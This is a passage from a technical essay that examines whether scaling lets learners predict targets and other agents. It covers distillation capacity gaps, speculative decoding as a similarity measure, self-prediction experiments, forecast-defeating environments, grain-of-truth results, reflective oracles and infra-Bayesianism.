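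The fitted law can't hold for arbitrarily good teachers, though. With a teacher at the fitted irreducible loss of 1.22, the formula gives the student in the table a loss of 3.2. But that teacher's probabilities would be the true ones, so distillation would have the same expected loss as ordinary training, with less noise, and the student should reach 2.48 or better. The capacity gap therefore applies to copying imperfect networks, and doesn't imply that a small model does worse as its target approaches the true probabilities.

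According to the two fitted laws, a student with unlimited data and the best teacher for its size reaches about the same loss as it would in ordinary training. This is expected, because distillation changes how training searches the hypothesis class but not the class itself. For the same reason, distillation can't remove approximation error.

### Other evidence on the capacity gap

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that larger image classifiers often make worse teachers, and that stopping the teacher's training early helps. They attributed the problem to a mismatch in capacity between teacher and student. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) adds that larger teachers are more certain, so their probabilities carry less information about the alternatives. It proposes distilling through a network of intermediate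 size, although Cho and Hariharan had found a sequence of distillation steps ineffective. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a rule for the best teacher size for each student size. Busbridge and colleagues treat its rule as a special case of their own that applies when the teachers are compute-optimal.

More recent results suggest that the effect depends on the measure used. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers and used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, with a mixture of the distillation loss and the ordinary loss. The table shows the student's improvement over ordinary training for the teachers that were trained on 300 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

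| Teacher's parameters | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

On text like the training data, replacing the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher with the largest one raises the student's loss by only about 0.003 nats per token, so the gains from a larger teacher level off more than they reverse. The reversal is clearer in benchmark accuracy, which is highest when the teacher is the same size as the student. A teacher can also help without being better than its student. One with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on only 30 billion tokens, made the student's perplexity slightly worse on text like the training data but raised its benchmark accuracy by 1.3%.

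Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. They used models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Increasing the teacher's size helped only up to about the size of the student. The smallest student reached an accuracy of 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. The 14-billion-parameter student improved with every increase in teacher size, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Each figure comes from a single run.

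The strongest doubts about whether small models can imitate larger ones concern chains of thought. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with up to 3 billion parameters learn better from short, simple reasoning than from long reasoning or from larger teachers. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran those experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and found that most students did worse after distillation than before it, so the comparison mainly showed which kind of distillation did less harm. The original study had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the extra examples that the stronger teacher could have provided.

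Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks where students had a lot to learn, and kept every example that a teacher got right. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation worked still showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared long reasoning with short, only 2 of 10 did. If one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did better than the other's or about as well. The capacity gap seems real, but a better teacher's other advantages often outweigh it.

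### Students that could match the teacher but don't

Size doesn't fully explain why students differ from their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture. The approximation error is zero in this setup because a student with the teacher's weights would match it perfectly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the student chose the same class as the teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. A different optimizer did worse, and in related experiments larger students were hardly any closer to their teachers.

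To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues started some students part of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way still did not converge to the teacher's weights, but one that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. On new images, the KL divergence from teacher to student was about 0.84 nats whether the student started from the teacher's initial random weights or from different ones, although the hypothesis class contained a perfect copy of the teacher.

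This is clear evidence against the strict form of premise 2, that training finds the best predictor in the class. It's weaker evidence against the looser form, that training finds one about as good, because in some of these experiments the student classified new images more accurately than its teacher, which it could only do by failing to copy the teacher. The result may also depend on the setting. On handwritten digits, a small network learned to copy its twin, with over 99% agreement on new images. In the language experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, students larger than their teachers sometimes had lower losses than the teachers at first, but with enough data their losses rose to match the teachers'.

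A student can therefore get closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. If the true probability of heads is 60% and the teacher gives 70%, a student that moves from 62% to 70% matches the teacher exactly but predicts less accurately. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this difference between mimicking a teacher and doing the task. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. Bao and colleagues found that whenever a student's accuracy fell late in training, its score from the teacher was still rising.

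### What imitation transfers

Developers often have only a stronger model's written answers, without its probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that training on such answers has limited value when the imitator starts out much weaker. Later results from training on written reasoning were more encouraging. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The smaller model could solve problems that its original version couldn't, even with many attempts. By contrast, reinforcement learning mostly helped models use solutions they could already produce.

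One possible explanation is that the small model learned to make better use of written steps, which let a network compute more than it can in a single pass. A student can learn a useful procedure from the teacher's text without matching the teacher's internal computation.

A student model learns its teacher's uncertainty less well when it is trained on too little of the teacher's probability distribution. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students only on their teacher's most likely token. These students became overconfident about real text, and more training made this worse. Students trained on the full probabilities stayed well calibrated.

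An imitator can also surpass the model it copies. In every pair that Bao and colleagues tested with a student larger than its teacher, the student's best accuracy was higher than the teacher's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by contrast, describes imitators as roughly limited by the capabilities of the model they copy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) suggests that larger students may surpass their teachers partly because a weak supervisor's errors may be harder for larger models to imitate. The paper warns that this difficulty may not last, since future models may be very good at predicting what people will think and say, including their errors.

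### Speculative decoding as a measurement

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model and also measures how well a smaller one predicts it. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The system accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). The output has exactly the large model's distribution.

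Suppose the large model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, while the draft model gives them 60% and 40%. The system accepts every proposed "yes" and three quarters of the proposed "no"s, so the overall acceptance rate is 60% + 30% = 90%. As Sharma (2026) explains in *TVP*, the rate is always the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, which equals

1 − TV(p, q), where TV(p, q) = ½ Σ|p − q|.

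TV is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An acceptance rate of 80% means an average TV of 0.2, which by a standard inequality means an average KL divergence of at least 2 × 0.2², or 0.08 nats. Conversely, an average divergence of 0.08 nats guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 80%. Chinchilla's model term is about 0.08 nats, so if that term is the approximation error, at least 80% of the tokens from the best network of Chinchilla's size would be accepted when checked against the true distribution of text.

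Small differences between the draft and target models accumulate quickly over a run of tokens. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) defines the acceptance rate for a token as conditional on the acceptance of all earlier ones, so the chance of accepting a whole run is the product of these rates. At a constant rate of 80%, the chance of eight acceptances in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If half of all passages are easy, with a rate of 100%, and the rest have a rate of 60%, the average at the start of a run is still 80%, but the chance of eight in a row is about 51%. Checking token by token also understates how similar the models are over longer stretches. A draft model that gives one token too much probability and the next too little may give the pair nearly the right probability, but the system can still reject the first token.

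Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured current rates in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* by retraining six kinds of draft model on the same data and testing them on ten benchmarks. The table shows the average number of tokens per step for Qwen3-4B, including the one the large model supplies itself. Eagle-3 proposes seven tokens one after another, and DSpark proposes them largely in parallel. The benchmarks are split into two groups by how uncertain the large model is about its next token.

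| Draft model | Low-uncertainty tasks | High-uncertainty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle-3 | 4.16 | 2.76 |
| DSpark | 5.38 | 3.83 |

With seven proposals and a constant acceptance rate a, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is (1 − a⁸)/(1 − a). Eagle-3's results therefore correspond to acceptance rates of about 80% and 65%. At 65%, the chance of eight acceptances in a row is 3%, and the KL divergence between the two models must average at least about 0.25 nats.

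These draft models read the large model's internal state, so the large model has already done much of the work of interpreting the text for them. The figures show how little computation is needed to predict the next few tokens given that state, and a small model that saw only the text could do worse.

The rejections also depend on how the draft model was trained, not just on its capacity. Sharma notes that if the draft model could match the large one exactly, the same distribution would minimize both KL divergence and TV and give the longest accepted runs. A model with limited capacity has to trade off errors at different positions, so the choice of loss matters. Sharma fine-tuned a draft model with a loss that shifted gradually from one similar to KL divergence to TV, and the large model accepted 9.8% more tokens per step than with the usual cross-entropy loss. The architecture was the same,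 so at least that part of the shortfall came from training.

### Models that predict themselves

Besides training models to imitate another model's outputs, researchers have trained them to answer questions about what a model would do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), one model learned to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and a second model, trained on the same kind of data, learned to predict the first model's responses. Every model tested predicted its own responses more accurately than another model did. The researchers ran the comparison in both directions between models such as Llama 70B and GPT-4o, so the advantage can't be explained just by one model being more capable. They concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

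*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a different explanation for why models predict themselves better. Another group found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. After controlling for similarity, the group found no further advantage for self-prediction. The paper accepts that models predict themselves better, because they can use their own learned abstractions, but it doesn't take this as proof that they are aware of how they process information.

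On either explanation, a model can predict some of its own behaviour without containing a second copy of itself. Demski and Garrabrant's size argument concerns a self-model that is complete in every detail. Predicting an answer to a prompt requires far less, and the model can use the same network that would produce the answer. But these experiments show only that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can, and it may still make many mistakes about itself.

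### Frozen and changing targets

In nearly all the imitation experiments, the teacher's weights never changed. Even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores texts the student wrote, the teacher's probabilities for any given text stay the same. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses methods that replace the teacher with stronger ones as the student improves. The developer decides when to change the target in these methods, and the student still has a fixed distribution to learn at each stage.

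The failures in these experiments probably carry over to targets that adapt. A student too small to match a frozen teacher doesn't gain capacity when the teacher starts to learn, and a training method that fails to find a fixed solution has no obvious advantage when the solution keeps changing. But two systems that adapt to each other might settle into simple behaviour that is easy to predict.

These successes carry over less well to targets that change. A draft model's 80% acceptance rate was measured against one set of weights, and it has to be measured again if the developer retrains the large model. Regularly retraining the small model may be enough if the target changes slowly. But a target that reacts to the predictions is a different problem, because the student's forecast then helps determine the right answer. There may be no perfect prediction to aim for, whereas a frozen teacher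 always provides one, namely its own distribution.

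## Learners that must model agents as complex as themselves

Premise 5 of the argument from scale requires the environment a network will face, including the other agents in it, to match the network's training distribution. There are three obstacles to this. The first is size, because a model of the world has to fit inside the world, and more parameters help with this. The second is that other agents may grow as fast as the learner, in which case more parameters help only if the learner outgrows them. The third is that other agents may respond to the learner's predictions, and more parameters don't help with this at all.

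### A world larger than the learner

Reinforcement-learning researchers call one form of the size obstacle the big world hypothesis. According to a notice of a talk by Khurram Javed from Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, the hypothesis holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a finite patch of a larger computation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white according to a simple rule about their neighbours, and in which one can build any computer. An agent made of finitely many cells has finitely many internal states, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour.

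Suppose a light flashes once every 2,000 seconds. A deterministic learner with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states. Its input doesn't change while the light is dark, so within 1,024 seconds it must return to an earlier state, and it then repeats the same cycle until the flash. It therefore can't distinguish the second before the flash from some earlier second. A learner with 11 bits has 2,048 states, which is enough to count to the flash.

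A large enough learner can represent any fixed pattern like this one, and even the 10-bit learner can keep its average loss to about 0.004 nats per second. Size alone is therefore not a serious problem for the argument from scale, which requires only an approximation that improves as the learner grows.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent in a big world should never stop learning. They define an objective called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's own past, and prove that an agent pursuing it does worse if it stops learning. The objective rewards continual change by design, so the proof doesn't show that agents with other goals must also keep learning. More surprisingly, deep networks without nonlinear units sustained their interactivity in the experiment, and did better with more layers, while interactivity collapsed in networks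 with standard nonlinear units. The nonlinear networks can represent far more functions, so this is another case where training failed to make use of the functions in the class.

### When the other agents grow too

Scaling laws describe learners that grow while their target, a body of text, stays the same. As an illustration (nobody has measured such a law), suppose that the reducible loss on another agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio of the two agents' sizes:

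gap = c(M/N)^α,

where N is the learner's size, M is the other agent's size and c is the gap when they are equal. If M is fixed, this has the same form as the model term in the Chinchilla law. The table uses c = 0.08 nats and α = 0.34. The two agents start out equal, and then the learner grows 1,000-fold.

| Growth of the other agent | Gap afterwards, in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.008 |
| 32-fold | 0.025 |
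| 1,000-fold | 0.08 |
| 32,000-fold | 0.26 |

If both agents grow equally, having a thousand times as many parameters doesn't help the learner. More agents could make the problem worse. If predicting 100 unrelated agents of the learner's own size is as hard as predicting one agent 100 times as large, the gap is 0.38 nats.

The formula assumes that a larger agent is harder to predict. This fits distillation experiments in which the divergence between a small model and its teacher grew as the teacher improved, but it doesn't always hold. Any two calculators that multiply correctly give the same answer, however complex they are inside. Predicting a faulty calculator also requires a model of its faults, so a better calculator can be easier to predict.

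Other agents may also be learning. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using data about the past. This works well if the environment stays the same, but agents that learn may have changed by the time they meet the new policy.

### A coin that defeats every forecast

An environment that reacts to the learner's forecasts poses a separate obstacle. For example, it can run the learner's own program before each coin flip, then choose heads if the learner gives heads a probability of at most 1/2 and tails otherwise. The learner never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, on every flip.

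Consider a coin that lands heads whenever the learner gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, so the coin lands heads. The forecast rises to 2/3, so the coin lands tails, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The coin therefore keeps alternating between heads and tails. The pattern is simple, but the rule loses at least 0.693 nats on every flip. Adding the hypothesis that the coin alternates wouldn't help for long, because the coin would stop alternating once that hypothesis dominated the forecasts.

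The learner's program determines every flip, so the sequence has zero entropy given the past, and all of the loss is reducible by definition. Yet no learner can reduce its loss below ln 2 on the coin built to defeat it. Universal approximation theorems don't apply, because they show that a good network exists for each fixed target, and this target changes with the network. A larger learner could run a smaller learner's program and predict the smaller one's coin perfectly, but its loss would still be at least ln 2 on the coin built to defeat it.

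The coin also limits which environments a computable learner can include in its hypothesis class. If the learner is a program, the coin is a program too. Suppose a Bayesian learner gave its own coin a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the Bayesian bound, its total loss on the coin could never exceed 100 ln 2. But the learner loses at least ln 2 on each flip, so it would exceed the bound by flip 101. Any positive prior leads to the same contradiction, so no computable Bayesian learner can include every computable environment in its class.

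Building the coin requires access to the learner's forecasts, which anyone can get by running a copy of a model with public weights. A rougher version needs only the learner's past choices and rewards. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, mice chose left or right and received water only if a computer chose the same side. The computer used the session's full history of choices and rewards to predict the mouse's next choice, then picked the other side. If such an opponent predicts 60% of choices correctly, the mouse gets water on 40% of trials, whereas a mouse that chose at random would get it on 50%, however good the opponent was.

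### Giving players a grain of truth

Game theorists have found conditions under which agents can learn to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves, and always do what is best given their beliefs. Each player must have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive prior probability to the others' actual strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which any player could gain only a little by changing strategy. The players' forecasts become accurate for the same reason as in the Bayesian bound, and best responses to accurate forecasts are close to an equilibrium.

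The theorem assumes realizability, so the difficulty is finding beliefs that satisfy this assumption. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a simple case that works. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the repeated version, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is another strategy of the same kind. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and finding the best response takes little computation because each strategy is specified by a single date.

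Enlarging this class slightly can leave the best response outside it. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show that this happens when tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing response too changes the other player's beliefs and hence its best strategy, which may then be missing from the class. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

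John Nachbar proved in 1997 that many natural classes can't have this property. His argument is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose the matching player settles on a deterministic strategy. The opponent could work out what that strategy will show and show the opposite, which is the same construction as the forecast-defeating coin, with another player in place of the environment. This counter-strategy is as simple as the original, since it only swaps heads and tails, so a reasonable class that contains one should contain the other. The matching player loses every round against it, but a player who had learned to predict it would win nearly every round, so the original strategy was far from the best response.

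Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions from Nachbar that no class of strategies can satisfy together in games like matching pennies. Players must learn to predict each other, the class must allow simple changes such as swapping labels, and each player must have a nearly best response within the class. The fourth condition, purity, requires that for each random strategy, the class contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random strategy assigns more than some fixed probability.

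In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young showed that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In matching pennies, a rational player is willing to randomize only if both choices look exactly equally good. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties practically never happen, so each player makes a definite choice. An opponent who could predict that choice would exploit it, which would give the player a reason to change it.

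### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class that does contain a grain of truth by letting every agent consult a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that reports whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The program may consult the oracle too, so its output can depend on the oracle's answers. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when it is exactly p.

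That exception deals with the forecast-defeating coin. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle instead returns yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A learner that predicts 50% still loses 0.693 nats per flip, but this is now the coin's true entropy, so the learner's reducible loss is zero.

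Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that programs with access to a shared reflective oracle can produce. It includes every computable environment. It also includes the Bayesian mixture over the class and the optimal policies for its members, so an agent can have equally powerful agents among its hypotheses. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates purity. One of its random strategies works through the list of all programs and at step t does the opposite of what program t would do. As a result, every deterministic strategy in the class at some point takes an action that this random strategy never takes.

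No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, though with no indication of how close each guess is. Their program fills in answers to the first k questions, runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds any. At k = 10 there are already over 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. The search doesn't have to try them all, but the construction only shows that limit computation is possible and doesn't provide a practical method.

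Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play either. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The matching agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads and so wins only a third of the rounds. Either agent could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither experiments because their priors imply that any deviation would probably lead to zero reward forever. Thompson sampling avoids this by having an agent pick an environment at random from its current beliefs, act optimally for that environment for a while, then pick again. Leike and colleagues show that such agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even one they don't know.

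Wyeth and colleagues extended this work to games with more than two actions and gave the full proof that players with a shared oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, again with limit-computable strategies. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the class is countable, so payoffs can't change by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle can also adjust beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value. This way of avoiding the result depends heavily on the idealization, since real agents have no device that creates exact ties.

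Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Independent developers would have no obvious way to give their systems a shared oracle.

### Agents that predict themselves

In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains both the agent and its surroundings. The agent can then use evidence about its own behaviour to learn about other agents.

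Relative scale is less of a problem if the agents are similar, because a description of the world needs to include what they share only once. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. A description of a world with two copies of it needs those 16 gigabytes once, plus a note that there are two copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that a prior that favours simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. In the toy formula, other agents count towards M only to the extent that they differ from the learner. Running the copy still takes computation, but an agent can use its own network to estimate what the copy would do.

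Self-prediction can also change which action is best. In standard game theory, two identical agents playing the prisoner's dilemma once should both defect, because neither agent's choice causes the other's. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice expects the two to match, so it cooperates and gets more than it would from mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs about how its own behaviour relates to the others'. Agents that have converged can still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently, because these beliefs are subjective.

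Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth by constructing a Reflective Universal Inductor, which they prove exists. Like the reflective oracle, to which it is an alternative, it can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use it. But its hypothesis class includes every computable universe, and the argument about the coin's prior shows that no computable Bayesian learner can have such a class. The framework therefore describes an ideal that practical systems could at best approximate.

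### Predicting agents well enough

Defenders of premise 5 can reply that useful predictions about agents rarely require simulating them. Someone who knows that a traveller wants to catch a flight can predict that she'll be at the airport without knowing her route. The more capable she is, the more reliable this prediction becomes, even if her reasoning is too complex to follow. This is a good reply to the obstacle of relative scale when the learner knows the agent's goals and cares mainly about results. It is weaker when the agent is an opponent trying to be unpredictable, or when the learner is uncertain about the agent's goals, as in Foster and Young's theorem.

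Randomization can also turn a modelling failure into irreducible uncertainty. If an opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin, a 50% forecast is exactly right, and no larger model could reduce the loss. But the forecast-defeating coin is certain to land heads if the forecast is 50%, so that forecast is still wrong.

A learner can also randomize its forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that this can keep it approximately calibrated against any opponent who can't foresee the random draws, meaning that its forecasts roughly match the observed frequencies in the long run. The forecasts may still carry little information about the next outcome.

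Coarse predictions are often enough for good decisions. In a common version of the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons without limit about everyone else, they all pick zero. But according to *Exploring a Dualism of Human Rationality*, Rosemarie Nagel found that people mostly reason only one or two steps ahead. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, and someone who expects others to do that picks 22. If half the players do each, the best choice is about 18.5, so a player with this crude model of the others does better than one who assumes everyone is perfectly rational and picks zero.

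This success depends on how the other players think, which can change. The same work notes that play moves towards the equilibrium as people learn. AI systems might also reason for more steps than people do. Small errors can add up over a long interaction, and coarse prediction fails when the result depends on the detail it leaves out, as in matching pennies.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

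Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets hypotheses describe only part of the world, so a learner doesn't need a complete model of other agents. According to AXRP, it also aims to handle environments that can simulate the agent and treat it better or worse depending on what it will do.

Suppose every odd-numbered flip lands heads, while an opponent too complex to model controls the even-numbered flips. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every flip, including the opponent's. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state that odd flips land heads and leave the others open. Formally, it is a set that contains every probability distribution under which odd flips land heads. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected reward within each set, then averages over its hypotheses:

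value of policy = Σ (weight of H) × (lowest expected reward for any P in H).

If an agent has only this hypothesis and can bet a dollar at even odds on any flip, it bets on heads for the odd-numbered flips and skips the others. It wins a dollar on every odd-numbered flip, whatever the opponent does. Against the forecast-defeating coin, an agent that allows for any outcome declines every bet, whereas a Bayesian that bets on the side it thinks more likely loses every time. If the agent has to choose a side in matching pennies, it could be certain to lose whichever side it picks. Choosing at random guarantees winning half the rounds on average, provided the opponent can't see the random draw.

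A partial hypothesis can be much smaller than the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class of hypotheses that each recommend one action in every situation, put a lower bound on that action's average outcome, and make no prediction about the other actions. The agent still needs a hypothesis that is true of its environment, but a true partial description is much easier to find than a complete one. The guarantee is only as strong as the description, so a hypothesis that allows any outcome is always true but guarantees almost nothing.

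Critics object that worst-case reasoning makes an agent too timid. Defenders answer that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, and that it can learn a hypothesis that limits the chance of disaster. Critics also note that many of the standard examples in its favour involve environments that predict the agent, where a Bayesian with a different decision theory might do equally well. Few people have worked through the mathematics because it is difficult. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in worst-case robustness, but the decision rule is designed to protect worst-case performance, so the result is weak evidence about average performance.

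Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't provide everything the argument from scale is meant to establish. Its guarantees concern reward, and a set of distributions doesn't provide a single forecast whose cross-entropy loss can be measured. Training requires language models to give every token a definite probability, even when the text depends on an agent they can't model, so they can't leave that part of the world unspecified.
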